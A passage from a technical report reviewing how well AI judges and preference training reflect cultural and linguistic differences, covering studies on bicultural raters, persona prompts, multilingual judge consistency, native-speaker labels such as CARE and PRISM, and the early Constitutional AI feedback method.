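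Across all the images, the American models leaned towards the Chinese pool only about 0.10 points less than the Chinese models did. This difference appeared in the size of the errors but not reliably in the correlations. With three models from each country, it could also reflect something other than nationality, such as model size or whether the model reasons before answering. GLM-5, a Chinese model, best fit the American ratings of American images.

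### How far ten raters can carry the result

The researchers recruited all ten raters, aged 24 to 30, through university-related groups on social media. The raters were bicultural, meaning that they knew both countries well. Lee and colleagues suggest that this probably reduced the disagreement between the pools, which is plausible. But it also means that the American scores come from five young Americans who know China well, and older Americans, or those without ties to China, might score the images quite differently.

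To check that the results weren't specific to generated images, the researchers repeated the study with 60 photographs, 30 from each country. The two pools of raters again disagreed, with a correlation of 0.06, the same as for the generated images of those subjects. Their ratings differed by an average of 1.53 points, compared with 1.72 for the generated images.

On the Chinese subjects, the judges' lean towards the Chinese pool fell from 0.44 to 0.18. On the American photographs, they leaned towards the American pool by 0.39. Averaged over all 60 photographs, they were slightly closer to the Americans, the reverse of the main result. Lee and colleagues present the photographs as a successful replication because the judges still treated the two sets of images differently. The reversal fits their view that the direction of the lean depends on which items are selected, but it also shows that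 a judge's overall lean means little without a description of what it judged.

The judges had to score pictures with a single digit and no explanation. A judge that compares two chatbot answers and gives reasons might behave differently.

### The same two countries in text

Models show the opposite tendency on survey questions. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten American and ten Chinese models a questionnaire about moral values and 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

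The researchers first standardised each respondent's ratings to remove any general habit of giving high or low scores. This largely removes the problem that makes the VOIR DIRE lean hard to interpret. On the questions about justifiable actions, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. Giving a model the nationality of the people it was compared with raised the similarity by only 0.04. Because the models answered the questions themselves, the results show which values a judge may start from, but not how it would score someone else's answer.

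### Personas for American groups

The closest text-only test of persona prompts for judges compares groups within the United States. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used 23 open-weight models to rate the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails. They had 43,402 ratings from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew.

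They compared the full spread of ratings, because an average can hide disagreement within a group as well as between groups. In one example, four men rated a comment about abortion laws 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. The study's similarity score is

s = 1 − (1/4) Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to 4,

where P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of ratings at or below k in the two sets. For the men and women, the four differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so s is 0.75. Identical sets of ratings would score 1.

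Without a persona, the judges matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a persona to the instruction-tuned models, the kind that developers use as judges, made almost no difference on average, but it moved them closer to some groups and further from others. Telling the judges to answer as a White person or a man moved them slightly closer to White or male raters, respectively, while telling them to answer as a Black person moved them further from Black raters, by 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness.

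The personas exaggerated some differences between groups, added others, and reversed one. Black raters scored comments 0.21 points more offensive than the average rater on the five-point scale, while the Black persona raised the judges' scores by 0.32. Women's ratings were almost the same as the overall average, but the female persona raised the scores by 0.16. Asian raters found emails less polite than the average rater did, but the Asian persona raised the judges' politeness scores.

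Personas improved the fit on politeness mainly because the judges had scored the emails too low for everyone, and most personas raised the scores. Only 5 of the 11 personas moved the scores in the direction in which the named group differed from the average. A persona can therefore appear to teach a judge a group's view when it only corrects a general error in how the judge uses the scale. Some of the improvement in VOIR DIRE could have the same cause.

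Results from smaller models are more favourable for some tasks. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of eight personal details about the rater on five open models of up to 12 billion parameters. On toxicity, four of the five models agreed better with people when the prompt included one to three details. Mistral's weighted kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ. Including all eight details was never best. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no details, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. With 255 combinations tested, the best one will look somewhat better than no persona by luck alone.

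### Asking for a forecast instead

A developer can ask a model to predict what a person from a given country would answer, instead of telling it to be that person. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares the two approaches for 13 combinations of language and country. Forecasts fitted people's answers better in all 13 with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 11 with a Qwen model and in 7 with Claude. The change is easy to make, but the test used survey questions, so it doesn't show that forecasting would help a judge choose between two answers.

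Safety ratings are also hard to predict. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict whether most raters in each of four groups of countries would consider an item unsafe. They trained two on human ratings and only prompted the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On the one dataset with ratings from all four groups, none of the models consistently did better than labelling every item unsafe.

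### Pools with less agreement

Raters within each of VOIR DIRE's two pools agree unusually well. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) recruited five raters in each of 12 countries to judge whether an AI in a short text had behaved badly, for example by encouraging a delusion. In a Philippine scenario, a user blames an illness on usog, a folk belief, and the AI helps them keep a log of symptoms for the doctor. Raters answered "yes", "partially" or "no". Agreement within countries, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria.

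The best of four AI judges, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with the majority label at a kappa of 0.63. Ayad and colleagues report that the judges' labels varied less between countries than the human majority labels did, and tended towards the most common view. This resembles the near-uniform scores in VOIR DIRE, but here it is hard to know how much a good judge's labels should vary. The French raters' kappa was 0.10, so another five could easily produce different majorities. The scenarios also differed between countries because a model rewrote each one for the local setting, whereas both pools in VOIR DIRE saw the same image. If Nigerians and Germans gave different labels, they may have been reacting to different texts.

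*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) also reports disagreement within countries, in situations where a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. People from five countries agreed with each other least when they judged situations in their own culture. Models could often match the majority's choice, but their estimates of how opinion was divided correlated with people's answers at 0.24 at most. For situations like these, even separate scores for each country would hide much of what a judge gets wrong.

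## Judging in many languages

Developers who train a chatbot in many languages often use one judge for all of them. The judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict on the same content in every language, and faithful if it gives the verdict that speakers of each language would give. Researchers have mostly tested consistency, but a judge can be consistent without being faithful.

Suppose a developer translates the Iranian taxi driver's offer and the two replies into English, Persian and Korean. A judge that picks the reply that accepts the offer in all three languages is consistent, but its choice is wrong by Iranian custom.

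Where preferences differ between societies, giving the same verdict in every language can be a fault. Suppose speakers of two languages compare the same 100 pairs of answers. The two groups agree on 80 pairs and have opposite preferences on the other 20. A judge that gives the same verdicts in both languages can match only one group on each of those 20 pairs, so its average agreement with the two groups can't exceed 90%. A judge that matched both groups on every pair would change its verdict on 20 pairs, and a consistency test would count all 20 as errors.

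A prompt's language is a poor guide to the user's society, as the Arabic prompts about Algeria and Saudi Arabia showed, so a judge shouldn't change its verdict just because the language changed. For arithmetic and factual questions, the verdict should never change with the language.

### The same answers in 25 languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on question answering, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue, across 25 languages in all. To keep the content identical, they had the judges assess the datasets' reference answers, so an ideal judge would accept every one. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a rater.

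They report an average kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect consistency. But the values they publish for each judge and task average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5. Only GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts averaged above 0.3.

These values make some of the judges look less consistent than they were, because kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the reference answers in question answering, so its verdicts in two languages would match 95.4% of the time by chance (0.9767² + 0.0233²). Its kappa of 0.14 then implies that they matched about 96% of the time. The same calculation gives a different result for two other judges.

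| Judge and task | Reference answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3, question answering | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o's kappa for summaries was the highest in the study, but its verdicts changed with the language far more often than GPT-3.5's did in question answering. Llama 3.3 rejected about a fifth of the correct answers, and which ones it rejected depended almost entirely on the language. Its agreement between languages was close to the 67% expected by chance.

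Verdicts in Spanish and German matched the English ones better than verdicts in low-resource languages did, which have little digital text for models to learn from. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, was not noticeably more consistent than the others. Combining several judges improved consistency, but Fu and Liu warn that a consistent judge can still be wrong in every language.

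### Translating a comparison

Training uses comparisons between answers more often than verdicts on single answers. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four judges on 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each pair in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English, and the judges compared the answers in each version. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts differed from the English ones, depending on the judge and the version.

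Judges are unstable even within one language. When Yin swapped the order of the two answers in English, 12.1% of verdicts changed on average, so changing the language was about as disruptive as changing the order. But changing the language also reduced accuracy, which was highest in English for all four judges and 2.7 to 6.0 percentage points lower in Chinese. For GPT-4.1 mini, the published figures imply that about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

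Some of this loss may come from the translations. GPT-4.1 mini was told to preserve every mistake when translating, but if it accidentally corrected the weaker answer, the original label would be wrong. After removing 19 items that an automatic check flagged as suspicious, Yin still found that 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts changed, though the check could not detect every change of meaning.

Yin also had the judges compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation, and they called 82.3% to 97.5% of these comparisons ties. When they did pick a winner, it was more often the Chinese version. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found instead that most models favoured English answers over answers in another language. Yin's prompt told the judges not to favour a language, which may partly explain the difference. *Fairness or Fluency?* also found that judges performed better in European languages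 than in African ones, and that the gap was wider for subjects related to culture.

A judge can rank answers correctly within each language and still score some languages lower than others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*, gave judges and reward models identical content in 23 languages and found significant differences in the scores. Suppose a judge scores four English answers 3.6, 4.1, 4.4 and 4.8, and scores their Swahili translations half a point lower. The order is the same, but a developer who trains only on answers scoring at least 4 would keep three in English and one in Swahili. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, a workshop version of the study, reports that such thresholds can produce huge differences in acceptance rates.

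GRPO would partly avoid this problem because it compares answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers are in Swahili, the half-point penalty cancels out. But if some are in English, they score higher, and the policy learns to answer Swahili questions in English.

### Different prompts for different judges

A developer may not find one prompt that makes every judge reliable, because a prompt's effect depends on the judge. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tried nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges in 27 languages and collected more than a million scores. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, and the choice of prompt explained 1.2%. The interaction between the two explained another 5.6%, because a prompt that raised one judge's scores could lower another's.

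Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's scores by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It lowered Aya Expanse's scores by 0.32 points on average, and by 2.16 in Yoruba. Gemma's increase may partly reflect its unusually low scores with the basic English prompt. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations could have caused some of the changes.

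Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced the most even scores across languages. Even scores don't show that a judge is accurate, however, because a judge that gave every text a 4 would be perfectly even. Telling the judge to act as an expert evaluator produced the highest average correlation with human ratings. But the two approaches weren't tested on the same tasks, because the researchers didn't use step-by-step reasoning for translation, which was the task in two of the three sets of human ratings.

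The only human ratings outside English were of translations involving African languages. For the prompts reported in the main results, the judges' scores correlated with these ratings at 0.22 to 0.46. With translated instructions, Gemma had the highest correlation and Aya the lowest.

### Agreement with speakers of ten Indian languages

Multilingual studies that use LLM judges don't always compare them with native speakers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges for several languages or for low-resource ones. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English. Eight made no such comparison, including three that used judges in low-resource languages.

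*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison with human judges in this report. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of ten Indian languages, half about local culture and the rest about health and finance. Thirty models answered them, with 12 to 20 per language. Workers at Karya, an Indian data company that recruits particularly from rural and marginalised communities, compared pairs of answers and scored individual answers. Three people assessed each item, for about 90,000 human assessments in all. GPT-4, the AI judge, did the same tasks.

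| Agreement | Cultural questions | Health and finance questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs: people with each other | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Pairs: people with GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Scores: people with each other | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Scores: people with GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The values are Fleiss' kappas. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other when comparing pairs, but it did much worse when giving individual scores, especially in Bengali and Odia.

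The most informative comparison is between the types of question. On cultural questions, people's agreement with each other on scores was only 0.02 lower than on the other questions, while GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.13 lower. Both types cover the same languages, so a weak grasp of the language can't easily explain that difference. Some cultural questions asked for explanations, such as why parents in Telugu tradition pay for a daughter's first childbirth, and GPT-4 may have lacked the facts needed to assess the answers. The study tested only one judge, which is now several generations old.

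### A question with a plain answer

Judges seem to do much better when the question depends little on taste. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models in eight languages to write articles about false claims. Native speakers labelled each response as complying or refusing, and agreed on 97% of an initial sample of 100. As judges, GPT-4o matched the human labels 90.1% of the time and Llama 3.3 89.9%.

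These percentages are not directly comparable with the kappas from India, because most of the responses complied, which makes agreement by chance more likely. If 85% of them complied, and the judge used the two labels about as often as people did, 90.1% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.61. That is higher than the 0.49 for choosing between answers in India, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

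### Good leaderboards from poor labels

Despite the modest agreement on individual items, the Indian study's leaderboards were similar whether people or GPT-4 did the judging. For rankings based on pairwise comparisons, Kendall's tau averaged 0.76. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.76 means that people and GPT-4 ordered an average of 88% of model pairs the same way.

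A leaderboard can tolerate many mistakes because it combines a large number of verdicts to answer one question. Suppose speakers of a language prefer model A's answer to model B's in a share q of comparisons, and a judge is right with probability p each time, whichever answer is better. The share of comparisons in which the judge picks A is

1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

If model A gives the better answer in 70% of comparisons and the judge is right 60% of the time, the judge will pick A in 54% of comparisons. Over 1,000 independent comparisons, it should pick A about 540 times, with a standard deviation of about 16, so it has a better than 99% chance of identifying A as the better model. But if its verdicts were used as training labels, about 400 of them would be wrong.

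The models on a leaderboard may also be easier to tell apart than the several answers a policy produces in training, which are similar in quality. The models in India ranged from GPT-4o to small models with little training in Indian languages.

In translation too, AI judges are better at ranking models than at judging individual items. The review of 33 papers cites 2025 work by Lu and colleagues in which judges ranked translation systems correctly 83% to 88% of the time, but were only about 51% to 55% accurate on individual segments of text.

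### Errors that do not average out

Training can also work despite many random errors if there are enough labels. Suppose that, on pairs like the taxi driver example, 60% of labels correctly favour insisting on paying and 40% mistakenly favour accepting the free ride. In the Bradley–Terry model, insisting still gets the higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, though the errors make the difference smaller.

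A shared cultural error has a different effect. Suppose a second judge labels 1,000 pairs, 900 ordinary and 100 that depend on taarof. It is right on 95% of the ordinary pairs, but on the taarof pairs it always picks the reply that accepts the free ride. Its overall accuracy is 85.5%, far better than the first judge's 60%. But its labels would train a policy to accept the ride, while the first judge's would train it to insist. More labels from the second judge would only reinforce the error. Adding other judges would help little if they shared the error, as models did in the follow-up to the American norms study.

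Such errors can also distort leaderboards. If two chatbots differ only in how well they handle taarof, the second judge will rank the better one lower, however many comparisons it makes. In India, GPT-4 as a judge ranked itself near the top of most leaderboards, while people ranked it in the upper middle. Watts and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards its own answers. But GPT-4 also ranked Google's Gemini Pro higher than people did, so it may instead have favoured a style that the two models share and that Indian raters liked less.

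## Training on the judgements of native speakers

More labels from an AI judge that misjudges a culture's preferences only reinforce its mistakes, so developers might instead collect labels from people who know the culture. *CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) tested this for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers rated answers to questions about each culture. The researchers then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on these ratings, and three clearly improved. But the training data differed from ordinary preference data in its questions as well as its labels, so the result doesn't show that the labels had to come from people.

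### How native speakers rated the answers

CARE has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 rated answers. The researchers took most of the questions from existing datasets and removed general ones, such as how many hearts an octopus has. Few of the remaining questions were about social norms or everyday habits, so native speakers who had lived abroad wrote about 650 more. They took ideas from social media posts about culture shock, which describe customs that locals rarely write down.

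Nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, answered the questions. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. Nine other native speakers re-rated a sample, and agreement was very high for questions about culture (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92).

The researchers had left out controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. They also made agreement more likely by telling annotators to rely on a reference answer and to consider accuracy, relevance and detail. An answer with wrong information was supposed to score below 6, and a correct answer was to score higher the more useful detail it contained. This task is closer to checking answers against a written norm than to expressing a preference.

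Annotators would have struggled with some questions without the reference. Native speakers knew the answers to between 87% and 100% of the questions about social norms without looking them up, but to only 17% of those about Japanese cultural entities and 20% of those about Arabic language and literature.

### What the training changed

Guo and colleagues made a preference pair from the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question. They trained the models on these pairs with DPO, one language at a time. The table gives average scores from 1 to 10 on 150 unseen questions per culture, before and after training.

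| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Llama's score on Chinese culture rose by 29%, the largest gain. Mistral hardly improved, and its score on Chinese cultural entities fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training works only if a model already has basic knowledge of the culture. The starting scores don't fit this explanation very well. Llama started only slightly above Mistral in Chinese and Japanese but gained much more. Qwen had the highest starting score in Chinese and gained only 0.33 points.

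A test using versions of the models with extra training on Japanese text supports the explanation better. The extra text raised Mistral's Japanese score from 2.34 to 3.41. Training on CARE's ratings then added 0.40 points, compared with 0.01 for the original Mistral. For Llama, the extra text added about 3.1 points and the ratings added 0.3 to 0.5. Both models gained more from the extra Japanese text than from native speakers' ratings.

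Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, an average over 150 questions has a standard error of about 0.2. Testing a model on the same questions before and after training reduces the error, but probably not enough to distinguish Mistral's gain of 0.08 points in Chinese from chance.

Prompting worked better than training for one model. When the researchers told the original Qwen to answer as a native Chinese person, its Chinese score rose from 7.29 to 7.94. But the equivalent prompt lowered Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07, so developers can't count on prompting.

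### GPT-4o graded the answers

All of these scores come from GPT-4o, which compared each answer with a human reference answer. Its ratings correlated with native annotators' ratings at 0.93, about as closely as the annotators' ratings did with each other. If the comparison included answers from both the strongest and the weakest models, much of that correlation may come from easy distinctions between very good and very bad answers.

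The scores show that training brought the models' answers closer to the reference answers. But native speakers didn't compare the models before and after training, so the scores don't show whether people in China, Japan or Arab countries would prefer the new answers.

GPT-4o, which graded the results, may also have favoured answers that resembled its own. It was one of the nine models that answered the questions, and it had the highest average score in all three cultures, so it probably wrote many of the preferred answers in the training pairs. Training on those answers would make the small models write more like GPT-4o.

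This is unlikely to explain the whole gain. OpenOrca, a general dataset used for comparison, always treats GPT-4's answer as better than Llama's, but training on it helped much less. The models trained on CARE also improved on two other cultural tests, BLEnD and INCLUDE, which use short answers and multiple-choice questions, except on the Arabic part of INCLUDE.

GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators also means that it might have been able to label much of the training data. People would still have had to write the reference answers and many of the questions.

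### Native labels and cultural questions

Guo and colleagues report that CARE outperformed general preference datasets 3 to 17 times its size. Those ratios match the sizes of the Arabic datasets and one Japanese dataset, which has 12,900 pairs. The Chinese datasets have only 1,100 to 2,000 pairs, compared with 1,513 training questions in CARE.

A bigger problem with the comparison than size is that CARE combines cultural questions with native speakers' labels, while the general datasets have neither. The gain could come from the questions, the labels or both. The published scores allow a partial comparison, shown here as the average change across the four models.

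| Training data | Questions | Source of the labels | Change in Chinese | Change in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Cultural | Native speakers | +0.48 | +0.45 |
| CARE questions with MAPO | Cultural | Translation model | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| HelpSteer3 | General | Human annotators | −0.25 | Not tested |
| UltraFeedback | General | GPT-4 | +0.08 | +0.34 |
| OpenOrca | General | Rule favouring GPT-4's answers | −0.17 | +0.15 |

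MAPO comes closest to testing CARE's questions without its human labels. The model in training writes its own answers, and a small translation model scores how well they match across languages. These labels don't use anyone's cultural preferences, yet MAPO achieved about 90% of CARE's average gain in Arabic, nearly two-thirds in Chinese and about 40% in Japanese.

HelpSteer3 provides the opposite comparison, because people labelled it but its questions are general. Its Chinese text is original rather than translated from English, but training on it lowered the average Chinese score. Training on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels and text translated from English, produced about three-quarters of CARE's gain in Arabic but used about three times as many pairs.

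These results suggest that much of CARE's success comes from the choice of questions. They can't show exactly how much, because the datasets also differ in size and in their answers.

A further experiment suggests that some of the gain had little to do with local knowledge. Training only on Chinese-language pairs about other countries apparently raised Llama's score on Chinese culture from 3.78 to 4.69, and adding pairs about China raised it only to 4.87. The training may mainly have taught Llama to give more detailed answers in Chinese, which received higher scores. In Arabic, though, pairs about other countries lowered Llama's score from 3.30 to 2.98, and adding pairs about Arab culture raised it to 3.50. This interpretation is tentative because the paper describes these figures in two slightly different ways.

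### The control experiment

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the questions, researchers could give native speakers and an LLM judge the same questions, each with two answers, and have them choose the better answer. The researchers would then train one copy of a model on the native speakers' labels and another on the judge's. Native speakers who hadn't labelled any training data would compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

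If people preferred the model trained on native speakers' labels, those labels would have contributed something that the judge's did not. If they had no preference, the judge would have been an adequate substitute for that kind of question. The judge would need to label the pairs both with and without reference answers, because a good result with them might depend on knowledge that people had already written down.

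The choice of pairs also matters. If the judge and the native speakers agree on 90% of 1,500 pairs, the two training sets differ in only 150 labels, and the trained models may be almost indistinguishable. CARE's pairs would probably produce high agreement because they contrast the best and worst of nine answers. A better test would include many close pairs with errors that are hard to look up, such as the Indonesian story's use of the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace.

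The final comparison would also have to be fairly large. If native speakers preferred one model's answers 55% of the time, the researchers would need roughly 800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual level of statistical significance. CARE's test sets have only 150 questions each.

### When native speakers disagree

Human labels can still produce a poor training signal if developers pool them. Suppose 60% of a country's raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% prefer A with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is

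0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

In the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. This gap matches neither group, since fitting the model to the larger group's labels alone would put A ahead by 2.20, and fitting it to the smaller group's would put B ahead by the same amount.

Training can turn this narrow lead into a near-certainty. DPO has a setting, β, that controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. CARE used β = 0.1. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and training fits the pooled labels perfectly, the odds of A become

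π(A)/π(B) = (0.58/0.42)^(1/β) = 1.38^10 ≈ 25.

The policy then gives A about 96% of the time, to members of both groups. Real training usually doesn't reach a perfect fit, but it still favours A for everyone. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions would only make the 58% estimate more precise. To serve both groups, developers would have to record each rater's group and either train separate models or give one model information about the user.

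Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when raters come from different social groups in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Raters differed on about 85% of the answers. Even within each social group, agreement on toxicity was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44.

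The researchers trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings raised scores for emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservatives' ratings, and training on White participants' ratings raised them by 0.046 compared with Black participants' ratings. These differences are modest compared with the 0.242 drop in toxicity between an untrained model and one trained on everyone's toxicity ratings.

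GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, which makes the group differences hard to interpret. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups may have applied different standards. A lower score from GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that Black users would find the resulting model less emotionally aware. The scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time, but those experts' standards may not match either group's.

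Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Training only on answers where all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, but that model had far less training data, because raters agreed on only about 15% of the answers.

The researchers argue that disagreement contains useful information. However, averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. An average preserves some information about how strongly people felt, but hides who disagreed with whom. The experiment therefore supports using more than the majority's verdict, but it doesn't show that keeping the ratings separate served minority groups better. The researchers also didn't train separate models for Americans and Germans.

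### Giving people answers they can choose between

Some larger datasets record who gave each rating, so developers don't have to pool the ratings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person to have two conversations on any subject, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

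PRISM links these ratings to each person's background and stated values, but its conversations are all in English and its participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated. At least 600 participants were in the British and American samples, so the 33 other national samples average at most about 27 people each. Participants also wrote their own messages, so people from two countries rarely rated the same answers, and a difference in their ratings could reflect what they asked about.

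A small experiment used PRISM to test whether raters' nationality affects a model even when the conversations are neutral. It trained copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on about 600 preference pairs each from American, British, Chilean and Mexican raters, using only conversations where raters could choose any subject. The trained models' answers to an international opinion survey were not reliably closer to those from their own raters' country. The American and British versions also had barely distinguishable writing styles. With such a small model and so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Still, it suggests that developers can't expect to teach a model a country's values just by recruiting raters there if the conversations don't involve those values.

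A narrow choice of answers can also prevent people from expressing their values. In the 15,000-person survey described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. The values in the models' English answers covered only 41% of participants' preference scores. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, didn't reliably widen the range of values.

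Asking a model for diverse values raised the share of four-answer sets that included traditional values from 15% to 60%. Sampling more answers without asking for diversity would be less efficient. As a rough estimate, if each answer independently has the same chance p of expressing traditional values, then 1 − (1 − p)^4 = 0.15, so p is about 4%. A rater would have to read about 23 answers for a 60% chance of seeing one that expresses them.

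Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's messages to try to train models towards traditional, secular, security-focused or self-expressive values. Four training methods, including DPO and GRPO, had little success with PRISM's original answers, even though those came from 21 models. All four did substantially better with the deliberately varied answers, which came from a single model. The models could evidently express these values but didn't do so by default.

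The researchers then used deliberately varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries as the survey. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so developers can see how much people disagree about the same set. Raters also explained 44% of their judgements in writing, which could help distinguish a difference in values from a mistake or a dislike of the wording.

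CARE could have the same problem that Zhang and colleagues found in PRISM. If all nine models made the same cultural mistake, even the best response would contain it, and training would still reward that response.

### How much training data concerns culture

Even good labels have little effect on a model's cultural behaviour if few of the questions involve culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used Cohere's Command A model to tag cultural content in 5.6 million examples from datasets used at different stages of training.

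| Dataset | Type of data | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | General text for initial training | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions and answers | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | AI-labelled preferences | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning problems | 0.8% |
| PRISM | Human-labelled preferences | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

The large drop after initial training comes mainly from the emphasis on mathematics, science and technology. Real users' conversations involved culture more often than Dolci Instruct or UltraFeedback did. Most of the cultural content in the tagged datasets was knowledge or general references, such as food and holidays, so it may help models more with answering factual questions than with understanding social expectations.

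In Sahu and colleagues' figures, the cultural share is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci Instruct, although they describe a steady decline from one stage to the next. The share does fall in seven of the eleven subject areas. In the humanities and arts, for example, it falls from 49% in Dolci Instruct to 36% in UltraFeedback. Dolci Instruct has a lower overall share because about 42% of its tagged examples are mathematics.

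The tags probably exaggerate the drop after initial training. Command A read whole documents in CulturaX but only users' messages in the later datasets, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. The category is also broad enough to include nearly 95% of translation tasks. People often disagreed about the cultural tags, with alphas of 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

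Training a 3.35-billion-parameter model on the cultural examples alone raised its accuracy on NormAd, a test of social norms, by only 0.2 percentage points and lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 5 points. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept all the examples and added tags identifying details such as the region and type of cultural content. NormAd accuracy rose from 65.4% without the tags to 73.4% with them, and the mathematics score did not change. Accuracy on BLEnD, which tests everyday cultural knowledge, fell by one point.

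## Generating cultural preferences without new human labels

Collecting native speakers' judgements in every country is slow and expensive, so some developers have models produce the labels instead. Whether these labels can represent a society's preferences depends on where the model gets its information about that society.

### What people supplied to early AI-feedback systems

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without asking people which answers were harmful. They gave an already helpful model prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model criticised its answer according to a written principle and then rewrote it, repeating this four times per prompt with a randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned another model on the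 rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model read both answers and one of 16 principles, and the researchers turned the probabilities it gave to options A and B into a label. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning.

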